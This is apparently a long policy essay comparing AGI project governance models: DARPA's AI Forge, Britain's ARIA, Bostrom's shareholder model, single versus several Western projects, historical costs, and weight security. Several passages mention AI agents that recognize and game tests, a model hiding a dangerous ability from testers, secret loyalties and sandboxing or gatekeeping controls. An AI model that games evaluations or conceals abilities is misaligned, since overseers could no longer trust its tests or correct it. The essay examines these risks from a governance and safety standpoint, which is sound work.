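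Several of the challenges would matter for any AGI project. One is to build sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do, on the assumption that the agent's goals may differ from its operator's. Another is to design tests that still predict how an agent will behave in real use, since capable agents can learn to recognize a test and game it. A third is to find ways to intervene while an agent is working, for example by taking away one of its tools.

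Universities will lead the AI Forge projects, with access to the companies' models and large computers. Nearly 130 universities and other academic institutions answered DARPA's first request for information. Each project lasts up to a year and costs from $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to the program manager's letter in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. A Governing Council chooses the winning teams, and Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles their contracts, according to GovSignals. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* says participants are expected to share the results among themselves, preferably under open-source licenses.

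DARPA's main argument for AI Forge is that companies neglect these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. That is plausible for work such as proving that an agent cannot leak classified data, but less so for interpretability, which Anthropic and others already fund. A year is also short for research on models that may change twice in that time. AI Forge is probably still worth having, because university researchers rarely get to work with the most capable models.

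DARPA also has a military purpose. It wants AI that armed forces can rely on in life-or-death situations and that can act too fast for traditional human supervision. Better control methods would make such systems safer and give commanders the confidence to use more of them. The people who shared the letter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, see the military connection as a benefit because they want safety research to reach military systems. That is reasonable, since the military will use AI with or without the research. But officials and companies agreed on the list of challenges, and few of them would support a project likely to conclude that some system should not be built at all.

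### ARIA, a civilian version

Britain copied much of DARPA's method but put the agency under its science ministry rather than its defense ministry. Parliament passed a law in 2022 to create the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which started work in 2023 with £800 million. Like DARPA, ARIA hires program directors for a few years and lets them choose outside teams, and the law provides for a high risk of failure.

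One of its programs, Safeguarded AI, began with £59 million. The researchers originally wanted a powerful AI to propose an action, such as a way of balancing an electricity grid, along with a mathematical proof that the action would keep risks below an agreed limit. Separate software, called a gatekeeper, would check the proof and block the action if the proof failed. The proof would be only as good as the description of the world it relied on, and writing such a description for a whole economy may be impossible. Still, a company racing to release a product would probably not have funded such an ambitious safety idea.

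Ministers have little say over ARIA's choice of research, though they can give it directions on national security grounds. Parliament also exempted ARIA from Britain's freedom of information law, which lets citizens demand documents from most public bodies. DARPA is subject to the American equivalent, with exceptions for classified material, so a civilian agency like ARIA can be less open than a military one.

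### Who would command the finished system?

Heilmeier's questions cover what difference a success would make, but not who would control it. For most of DARPA's work this omission is reasonable, because a better sensor or a lighter aircraft goes to an armed service that already has rules and commanders. With an AGI, the most important decision would be who takes control of it, and DARPA's method leaves that decision to whoever takes over after DARPA.

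The military is the most likely recipient of the agency's technology. DARPA used to explain on its website that when a program ended, the technology became available to the armed services and defense contractors. Strategic Computing had a military customer for each of its applications from the start. DARPA has no control over a technology after handing it over. In the late 1990s it worked with the Army on Future Combat Systems, a plan to use robots in ground warfare. The Army rushed into acquiring the system, and the defense secretary canceled it after the government had spent about $20 billion. A similar rush to acquire AGI could do harm that canceling the program would not undo.

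DARPA could keep control of a project for longer if it had to. It built a network of sensors to detect Soviet nuclear tests and ran it for about 20 years before the Air Force took over. But its managers' short terms would be a handicap here, because the person who best understood an AGI's failed safety tests might have returned to a university by the time military commanders asked about them.

Congress could decide the matter in advance. Since 1989 it has let DARPA write agreements that do not follow the usual government purchasing rules. An agreement with an AI company could require the researchers to stop if a model passed a certain level of capability, and to hand the weights only to a named custodian. That would be better than leaving the question open, but Congress would still have to choose between a general, a civilian administrator and an international council as custodian, which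 are the options the other models offer.

According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force to work directly with six leading developers, and the director of national intelligence may let the industry create a body to regulate itself.

### Is dispersal a safeguard?

Supporters of the model can answer that an AGI project is safer if nobody commands all of it. If a dozen teams each held part of the knowledge, no president or company head could take all of it with one order. A researcher who lost an argument in one team could join another or publish, which Szilard could not do in 1945. The teams would also make different mistakes, and one might notice a danger that the rest had missed.

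This is a good argument for dispersing research, and it explains why open university projects suit safety work better than a single secret laboratory does. It is less convincing for the finished system. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips under one operator's control, so the teams would eventually have to combine their work, and whoever ran the chips would hold the weights. If several teams trained their own models, there would be several AGIs under different people's command, and the public would depend on the least careful of those people.

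Dividing the work among separate teams also divides the power to pause it. If one team's safety tests gave ambiguous results, its program manager could order the three-month delay that Aschenbrenner imagines faster than any CERN delegate or American senator could. But the other teams would continue, and they might have an incentive to hurry, since DARPA rewards the approach that gets results first. Only the director or someone above could halt them all, and a project whose director can do that has a central command.

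### The five questions

| | DARPA | AI Forge | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the orders? | The director and program managers, under the defense secretary | A Governing Council chooses projects; universities lead them | Its own directors; ministers, on national security grounds |
| Who pays? | Congress, through the defense budget | Federal agencies, including DARPA and the NSF | The British government |
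| Who is told? | Congress; the public, unless the work is classified | Participants, and probably the public through open-source releases | Parliament, through reports and accounts; citizens have no right to its documents |
| Who can refuse or stop the work? | Managers and the director; Congress, by withholding money; a team, by turning down a contract | The sponsors, by withholding money; a university, by not applying | Program directors; ministers, by withholding money |
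| Who answers for it afterwards? | The director, to Congress, until the handover; then the new owner | DARPA and the NSF for the spending; nobody yet for later uses | The chief executive, to Parliament, for the spending; nobody yet for later uses |

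## The case for leaving AGI with regulated companies

Every approach described so far would have governments build AGI or fund the attempt, although companies already employ most of the leading researchers and own the leading AI models. Some analysts would leave the work to those companies and have governments regulate them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed this view furthest. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI, that people and governments around the world own shares in them, and that the host state set the rules. He thinks the present situation roughly approximates this model. In a later version of the paper, he added that he did not hold the idea with great conviction but wanted it worked out so that people could compare it with the alternatives.

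### How Bostrom's model would work

His most detailed example is a single American company, AGI Corp. Anyone in the world could buy its shares, including the governments of rival powers, though each country might be limited to 20 percent. Shares would carry different numbers of votes, for example one for Class A, ten for Class B and 1,000 for Class C. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted a set of rules on responsible AI could buy Class B or C. Founders might receive some Class C shares.

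Votes could easily end up much more concentrated than shares. If each Class C share carried 1,000 times the votes of a Class A share, and founders held 1 percent of the shares as Class C and the public the other 99 percent as Class A, the founders would cast 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91 percent. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread too, but founders can keep control of a company even when everyone can invest in it.

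AGI Corp's charter would require the board to meet more often than usual and give it resources for checking on management. The company could be a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Ideally, charities with a duty to all of humanity would own a significant part of it.

The US government would keep its ordinary power to regulate. It could forbid the release of an unsafe product, halt work on stronger models until the company met certain standards, and insist on vetting staff. In the single-company version, the government would also help AGI Corp stay ahead with subsidies, a waiver of antitrust law and limits on competitors' access to chips. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several. With several, there would be no special help, and the industry would look much as it does today.

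In return for this investment, the government would promise not to nationalize AGI Corp, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares, ideally in laws and treaties. The company could make seizure harder by putting data centers abroad. Bostrom also suggests a technical lock that lets the data centers run only while enough countries keep sending them signed messages. If there were nine countries and the minimum were four messages, at least six countries would have to stop sending them to shut the data centers down.

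These protections conflict with the regulation. A data center in another country would make a seizure harder, but it could also make it harder to enforce an order to stop training. Rapid progress causes a similar problem. Bostrom argues that if AI improves very quickly, lawmakers will not be able to write rules in time, and the company and the government will have to work closely together through a standing task force, officials stationed inside the company or a formal partnership. Investors might then reasonably doubt that the company was still independent.

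### Why he prefers it when time is short

Bostrom's model would rely on companies that already exist and shareholders' rights that courts already enforce. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate that relies partly on its writers' own judgment, estimates that his model would take months to set up, while a Manhattan- or CERN-style project would take years. Bostrom also thinks existing AI companies and their investors would fight a plan that took the work away from them, whereas his plan would pay them.

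He argues against a Manhattan-style project on the grounds that private money would spare taxpayers a huge bill and that a company and a government could check each other. Rival states would still have reason to build their own AGI, but a share in the American profits might make them slightly less desperate to win. He also argues against a CERN for AGI, because staff from all over the world, some with diplomatic protection, would make theft hard to prevent. He views Intelsat more favorably. This satellite consortium had a commercial side, and its member states had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. He concedes that other countries might find an official partnership more legitimate than an American company. But he objects that only states could own Intelsat, because he thinks wealthy private shareholders would help defend a project against seizure.

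Bostrom also claims that his model would be fairer than an American government project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If the 4.2 percent of the world's people who live in the United States shared an AGI project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. The difference is small, and an American without savings would have a vote under a government project but nothing under Bostrom's model. His stronger point is that foreigners would get at least something.

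Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety who turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected that the model would legitimize an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that they had acted under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax very large gains more heavily. His reply addresses the unfairness of the windfall better than the incentive it creates, because future founders would still expect to get rich.

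Bostrom accepts that a pause in AI development would need a different proposal. It is also doubtful that the US government could keep the promises he wants from it. It already reviews foreign stakes in defense companies and can block or cap them. If AGI mattered as much to war as he thinks it might, officials would probably want to do the same with AGI Corp, which would shut out the rivals whose investment was supposed to ease the race.

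### One Western project or several?

Like a Manhattan-style project, AGI Corp would be the only AGI project in the West. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treated whether to have a single project as a separate question from who should own it.

Merging Western companies into one project would end most racing between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit could be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow the companies down, and competition sometimes helps safety. Rivals examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look responsible.

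The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips would speed up the work and could widen the American lead, leaving more time for a pause near the end. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically awkward to pause when a pause mattered most.

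Combining AGI development into one project could also either improve or weaken security. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defenses were ready. The government could instead supply or require strong protection at several companies.

Forethought is less uncertain about concentration of power. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and no commercial reason to sell its best systems. Its leaders would also work closely with the White House. These conditions would make it easier for a small group to build an AI with secret loyalties, or to use a lead in AI to seize power. Designers could build checks and balances into the project, but its leaders could later remove them, whereas a company that stopped serving its customers would lose them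 to a competitor.

Forethought's researchers think it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad overall, and they say no one should be very confident that it would be good. Their best guess is that it would do net harm because it would concentrate power. That guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, is below 10 percent. Someone who shared Tegmark's fears could accept their analysis of power and still want a single project that was able to stop.

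They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could compete but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second design keeps most of the advantages of competition and lets the central body halt all the companies at once.

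Aschenbrenner expects the companies to merge regardless of what anyone prefers. Forethought answers that rising costs would reduce the number of companies, but not necessarily to one, because two can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. The government could also protect its interests through contracts. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a LessWrong post, compares AI with electricity, aerospace and the internet. A commenter replied that none of those industries had a single asset like model weights that a rival could steal. The risk of theft is a good reason to expect heavy government involvement, but it does not require a merger.

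### What the older programs cost and how long they took

Chessen and Martell wrote that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP annually, equivalent to $100 billion today. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives the same percentage for both programs, but only for each program's peak year of spending.

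The averages are about half that:

- The bomb project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946. American GDP over those five years came to about $1,050 billion, and 2.2 ÷ 1,050 is 0.21 percent.
- Apollo cost $25.8 billion from 1960 to 1973, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* GDP over those 14 years came to about $12,400 billion, and 25.8 ÷ 12,400 is also 0.21 percent.

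The evidence supports the peak figure. Apollo's budget for 1966 was $2.97 billion, or 0.37 percent of a GDP of roughly $800 billion. According to Gosling, the Manhattan Project was spending $100 million a month by mid-1944, and a full year at that pace would have been about 0.5 percent of GDP. The Congressional Research Service dates the project's peak to 1946, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts it in 1944. 1944 is much more likely, because Brookings counts $1.89 billion through 1945, which leaves only about $0.3 billion for 1946.

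In today's economy of roughly $31 trillion, 0.4 percent is about $124 billion and 0.21 percent is about $65 billion. Chessen and Martell's $100 billion is therefore a fair figure for a very expensive year, but not for a typical one.

Companies already spend far more than the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. Forecasts from early 2026 put that year's capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at roughly $650 billion. As a share of the economy, that is about five times what either program spent at its peak, although not all of it is for AI and some of it is outside the United States.

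The table also compares founding times with the speed of AI progress. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The last column divides each founding time by 3.6 months to show how many doublings would fit within it.

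| | Yearly cost | Share of GDP | From decision to first operation | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $440 million on average | 0.21 percent; about 0.4 at peak | Full-scale approval, December 1942, to first bomb test, July 1945: 31 months | 8.6 |
| Apollo | $1.8 billion on average | 0.21 percent; about 0.4 at peak | Kennedy's speech, May 1961, to Moon landing, July 1969: 98 months | 27 |
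| CERN | About $1.5 billion now | Under 0.01 percent of its members' GDP | Convention signed, July 1953, to first accelerator, August 1957: 49 months | 14 |
| DARPA | $4.3 billion in 2026 | 0.01 percent | Plan announced, November 1957, to first projects, March 1958: 4 months | 1.1 |
| Four large technology companies | About $650 billion in 2026 | About 2 percent | Already operating; xAI, another company, says it built a large data center in 122 days in 2024 | 1.1 |

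The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Gosling writes that no single decision created the bomb project, and counting from October 1941, when Roosevelt gave Bush the go-ahead, would add 14 months. DARPA's four months also make it look fast, because they cover only the time it took to start paying for research. ARPANET, its best-known success, took more than three and a half years from funding to first signal.

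METR found that public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend in task length continued for another 31 months, that limit would grow almost 400-fold, to about five years of one person's work. The trend is not reliable enough to extend over Apollo's 98 months, but a government that began an AGI project at Apollo's pace would very likely finish after companies had built AGI. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the trend is an imperfect measure of progress toward AGI, but it would have to be very wrong before a project that took four or eight years to set up could finish first.

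This argument is much weaker against a government that takes over existing work, because it could use a company's laboratory, if it can get access to one, instead of founding its own.

### How a government could get what it lacks

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts to estimate the chance that the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold would come from a government-led project, assuming that someone in the United States built it by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if officials decided when training started and stopped and also acquired the finished model. The average estimate was 34 percent, with a range of 11 to 61 percent. Participants thought a consortium of laboratories was the most likely form (14 percent), followed by a single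 contractor (9), a government laboratory (4), nationalization partway through (4) and legal compulsion (3).

In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), economist Sebastien Laye took the study as confirmation that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible. A one-in-three chance of a government-led project does not support that conclusion. Laye's plan is still a plausible compromise. The government would set goals and tests, coordinate computing power and provide security, as it did for Covid-19 vaccines, and companies would do the research.

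Contracts are the least coercive method. Bostrom points out that the Pentagon has great control over companies such as Lockheed Martin without owning them. It is their main customer, grants their staff security clearances, and stations inspectors in their plants. The Pentagon would have less control over an AI company that earned most of its money from the public. But a contract could still secure the company's researchers, chips and models together, which no new agency could quickly assemble.

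An equity stake would give the government shareholder votes. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed public ownership of half of each major AI company. A "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions, would cost much less and could be limited to the release of dangerous models. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* warns that a government acting as regulator, customer and shareholder at once will end up directing the industry. Ownership could also weaken regulation, since a government with half the shares would lose money whenever it delayed a product.

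The government could move faster by compelling companies to cooperate. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company disclose what it can produce and put government orders first. That could secure chips and computing time, but it would work badly for staff, because the researchers who understand a model could resign, and many have other offers.

Buying a company outright would be the most expensive route. In August 2025, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion, about 40 times DARPA's 2026 budget. The government could buy a copy of a model's weights for much less, but at the current pace of progress the copy would be out of date within months unless the contract also covered later models.

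A company might even ask the government for help. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a Chinese AGI program, participants learned that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted direct government support. They stressed the need for a framework for dealing with such companies. It would be far better to negotiate the terms of any support before a company asks for it.

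### Company heads and the president's nuclear authority

The main objection to leaving AGI with companies is that very few people would make the decisions. Gibbons compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this arrangement, members of Congress have proposed limits on it, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch.

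Gibbons does not claim that releasing a model is like launching a missile. The harm would come later, when other people used the model to attack computer systems or design a biological weapon. But companies release models as a routine part of their business, whereas everyone understands that deciding to launch a missile is grave. Voters also choose the president, while nobody outside OpenAI chose Sam Altman. When OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, he returned within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

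Company heads could also refuse a government. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, from the venture capital firm a16z, describes a scenario in which a private company built the atomic bomb and Oppenheimer, speaking for its board, offered the president only conditional access. The scenario is meant to sound absurd, but the scientists at Chicago would have welcomed an employer who could say no, which they did not have under Groves. A private veto can be a danger or a safeguard, depending on who holds it and what the government wants to do.

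Supporters of the company model reply that regulation and competition limit what the head of any one company can do. Customers and employees can leave for a rival, and competitors have reason to publicize a dangerous fault. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Unlike Szilard and his colleagues, they could petition openly.

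Competition is a poor restraint on release, however, because, as Bostrom himself notes, if one company holds back a harmful product, another may sell it. Regulation could do better, but so far it requires much less of companies than this approach needs. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Neither requires a company to get a license before training or releasing a model. In July, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing, which American law does not yet require.

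### The five questions

In Aschenbrenner's example of an ambiguous safety test, the head of a company today could quickly order the three-month delay, but would know that competitors were continuing their work. AGI Corp could wait if its lead was large enough, and the US government could make it wait. Under Forethought's central approval body, a worried official could delay all Western companies at once, but not Chinese ones.

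| | AI companies today | Bostrom's AGI Corp | Several companies with a central approval body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the orders? | Each company's head, under its board | Its managers and board, under whoever holds most votes | Each company's head, within limits that the body sets |
| Who pays? | Investors and customers | Investors worldwide and customers, perhaps with subsidies | Investors and customers |
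| Who is told? | Investors, and regulators where the law requires it | Shareholders and the host government | The approval body, before large training runs |
| Who can refuse or stop the work? | The company's head or board; governments, if they pass a law | The board; the host government | The approval body, for all of them; each company, for its own work |
| Who answers for it afterwards? | The company, to investors and the courts | The board, to shareholders and the courts | The companies, to the courts; the body, to the government that created it |

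## Whether an open project could keep its models secure

A project could publish its budget and still keep its model weights secure, but both sides of the debate tend to treat openness as a single choice. Supporters of a Manhattan-style project argue that openness would give the work to China. Supporters of the Apollo and CERN models reply that nobody can hold a secret project to account.

### Four things a project could disclose

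The least risky facts to disclose are that the project exists and what it costs. With that information, a legislator in Representative Engel's position could ask whether the money was well spent. A rival would learn how serious the project was and, from the spending on chips, roughly how large a model it could train. The rival could probably find out both anyway, because a data center that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide.

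Safety findings are more sensitive. Publishing them lets outsiders judge whether the work should continue, as the Apollo 1 investigation did. But a published flaw in an AI model can also show people how to exploit it, whereas the flaw in NASA's hatch was no use to the Soviet Union. Browser security has a similar problem, because Firefox's developers publish some fixes before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Waiting to publish until users have the fix removes most of this danger. However, some flaws in AI models have no known fix, and a project might have to keep those secret for much longer.

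If a project published its methods, as CERN must, outside scientists could repeat its work and find mistakes. But rivals would also gain a great deal. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief with enough chips and engineers could use stolen methods in every later model, whereas stolen weights would provide only one model.

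Methods and safety findings are also hard to separate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. A rival that got the technique early could have made its language models much more useful. Yet researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as safety work. They could not have decided whether to publish by following a rule that safety research is public and methods are secret, because their work was both.

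Publishing the weights is probably the form of openness that adds the least accountability and the most risk. Researchers could test the model for hidden behavior, but they would not learn who ordered it built or what the government was using it for, and they might not learn how it was made. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which includes the training data and code. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full data recipe. A criminal with the weights could strip out the safeguards and pass the model on, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, and nobody could recall the copies.

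### What Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviet Union

The Manhattan Project leaked badly, even though it is the usual example of what secrecy can achieve. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, worked on the plutonium bomb. In June 1945 he gave a detailed description of it to Harry Gold, a Soviet intelligence courier. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies* calls this the most damaging leak from Los Alamos and the blueprint for the first Soviet bomb.

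Theodore Hall, whom Pruitt describes as the project's youngest physicist, offered his help to the Soviets while on leave in New York in late 1944. He also told them about the plutonium bomb. Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. American officials identified Hall from decrypted Soviet cables but never charged him, largely because a trial would have revealed that they could read the cables.

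Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviets mostly fall between one and two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range for Fuchs alone in an interview that a newspaper reported in November 1950 (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years for all the scientists who spied. The historian John Earl Haynes goes further in the museum's account, saying that the spies saved Soviet scientists from repeating the Americans' failed approaches, so the Soviets needed only a fraction of the time, money and workers.

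Haynes's claim about time is hard to reconcile with the dates. Stalin made the bomb a top priority after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first one four years later, whereas the Americans had needed 31 months from full-scale approval. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors, which Fuchs could not do for them. The American monopoly lasted 49 months. On the lower estimates, it would have lasted 61 to 73 months without the spies, so they shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

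The Manhattan Project had serious counterintelligence. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. The project also seems to have kept its secrets from its wartime enemies, since the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014) names the Soviet Union, not Germany or Japan, as the country that infiltrated it. But the Soviet spy ring heard of the bomb program before the FBI did, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, while officials were keeping it from nearly all of Congress.

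Defenders of secrecy can answer that Fuchs and Hall did their worst damage at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had won an exception to Groves's strict compartmentalization. Stricter rules might have limited what each man knew, but they would also have slowed the physicists, and Fuchs needed to understand the bomb to do his job. Dean thought only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make one. Fuchs was as well informed as any of them, so keeping the group small was not enough to protect the secret.

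None of this secrecy required hiding the budget from Congress, since a legislator could have judged the project's cost and progress without seeing the bomb's design. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government tried partial openness by releasing the Smyth Report, an official history for the public. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how the report had to balance disclosure against secrecy. It explained the general physics and the project's organization but left out implosion, the method of detonating the plutonium bomb, although Fuchs had already told Moscow about it.

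An AGI project would lose more from a theft than the Manhattan Project did. The Soviet Union still had years of construction ahead after it received Fuchs's drawings, but a government that copied an AGI's weights could run the system as soon as it had enough chips.

### How hard it is to guard the weights

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. It defined five security levels according to which attackers each level should stop.

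| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
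| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection |

The limit on outgoing data works because the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes, which gives guards time to notice. The limit does little to protect methods, since an employee can explain an important idea in conversation.

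RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels therefore rest on informed judgments that nobody has been able to test.

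Companies do not publish their security levels. Lisa Thiergart, a security researcher, estimated in a talk (*Security*) that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about SL3. If these estimates are right, the companies can probably keep out criminals but not a determined government. Aschenbrenner had doubted in *Situational Awareness* that they were on course to protect superintelligence even from North Korea.

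Thiergart also helps lead a nonprofit task force that wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its members include security staff from leading AI companies. In the March draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They would keep the weights in enclaves inside an isolated network, allow only approved code to run there, and require two people for critical operations. They are unsure whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough. If it cannot, they suggest classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. A government could provide all of these without running the project.

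Some of the more open designs would struggle to meet the draft standard. It confines each enclave to a single building, and large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by Max Reddel and Bálint Pataki of the Brussels think tank CFG, proposes up to five separate campuses with fast connections between them. These rules might make it impossible to train one model across all five. RAND also found that developers would need more research before they could serve a model to the public at SL5. A program meant to spread AI through the economy, as Chessen and Martell want, would therefore have to accept weaker security for the models it offered or offer less capable ones.

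Methods are harder still to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal them and make compartmentalization the central defense, as Groves did. At the highest levels, researchers might be restricted in where they could travel and whom they could talk to. These limits would make it harder for a rival to piece together the methods, but employees would also be less able to see that something was going wrong.

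### What a three-month lead is worth

Some people doubt that guarding weights is worth the effort when open-weight models are so close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, 93 days is 0.85 of a doubling, so the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model could.

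This suggests that keeping the weights secret protects a lead of only about three months for a model already on sale. A government that stole the weights would gain little over one that waited for a comparable open model. It would waste money to guard a model indefinitely after open models have matched it.

The three-month figure is much less informative about a secret AGI project. Raschka compares publicly available models, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A project's best model would be unreleased, so a thief could gain those three months plus however long the project had kept the model private.

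The size of the gap also depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private tests probably measure general ability better, because developers may have tuned their models to the public ones.

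The gap between open and closed models is small partly because developers of open models can learn from published research and from closed models' answers. They might fall further behind a project that neither published its research nor sold access to its models.

Three months could also matter far more later than they do now. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research, where AI might make a year's progress in a few months. A short lead could be decisive in that period if Aschenbrenner is right about it. If he is wrong, a project would give up less by being open than he thinks, but it would have to decide how open to be before anyone knew whether he was right, and it could not take back weights it had published.

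The American government has so far not restricted open-weight models. It debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one, according to Mozilla.

### Releasing a dangerous model to a few users

In 2026 Anthropic tried something between secrecy and general release. It judged its Mythos model too good at finding software flaws to offer to everyone, and gave access only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* These users could repair their systems without holding the weights. But their head start over attackers may last only until an open-weight model can do the same work, so it helps only defenders who move quickly.

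Restricted release also lets whoever controls the model choose who uses it. The Cairo Review describes reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which is a very different purpose from repairing software.

The government ordered a temporary restriction on Fable 5, the version of the model meant for the public, because it believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards. It gave no specifics, and Anthropic said the problem was limited. Outsiders could not tell whether the restriction was justified, because the safety finding behind it was secret. The Cairo Review found that officials, cloud companies and the laboratory had improvised the decision, and that nobody had clear authority to make it. A June executive order lets companies voluntarily give the government access to new models for 30 days before release, but it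 does not create a licensing requirement.

CFG's plan would make such distinctions permanent through tiers of security and access. Reddel and Pataki want outside companies to help turn research on the open tier into uses in robotics, science and public services, while sensitive work gets the strictest protection. Tiers are a sensible way to avoid treating a medical tool like a cyberweapon. But whoever assigns them would have a lot of power, and Reddel and Pataki do not name that person or body. A manager would have a reason to label an embarrassing safety result sensitive, since that would limit who could see it.

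### A public budget and secret weights

A government could combine these approaches by giving different people access to different things.

| | Who would see it |
|---|---|
| Existence and budget | The public, apart from details of how the project guards its computers |
| Safety findings | Legislators and inspectors with security clearances, in full; the public, through incident reports |
| Methods | Staff who need them, and inspectors |
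| Model weights | Nobody outside the secure site; inspectors would test the model there |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. If an engineer found that a model in such a project had hidden a dangerous ability from its testers, the engineer's report would go to the project's leaders, its auditors and a separate risk team. Urgent reports can travel quickly. For example, an American warning system set up in 1959 cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

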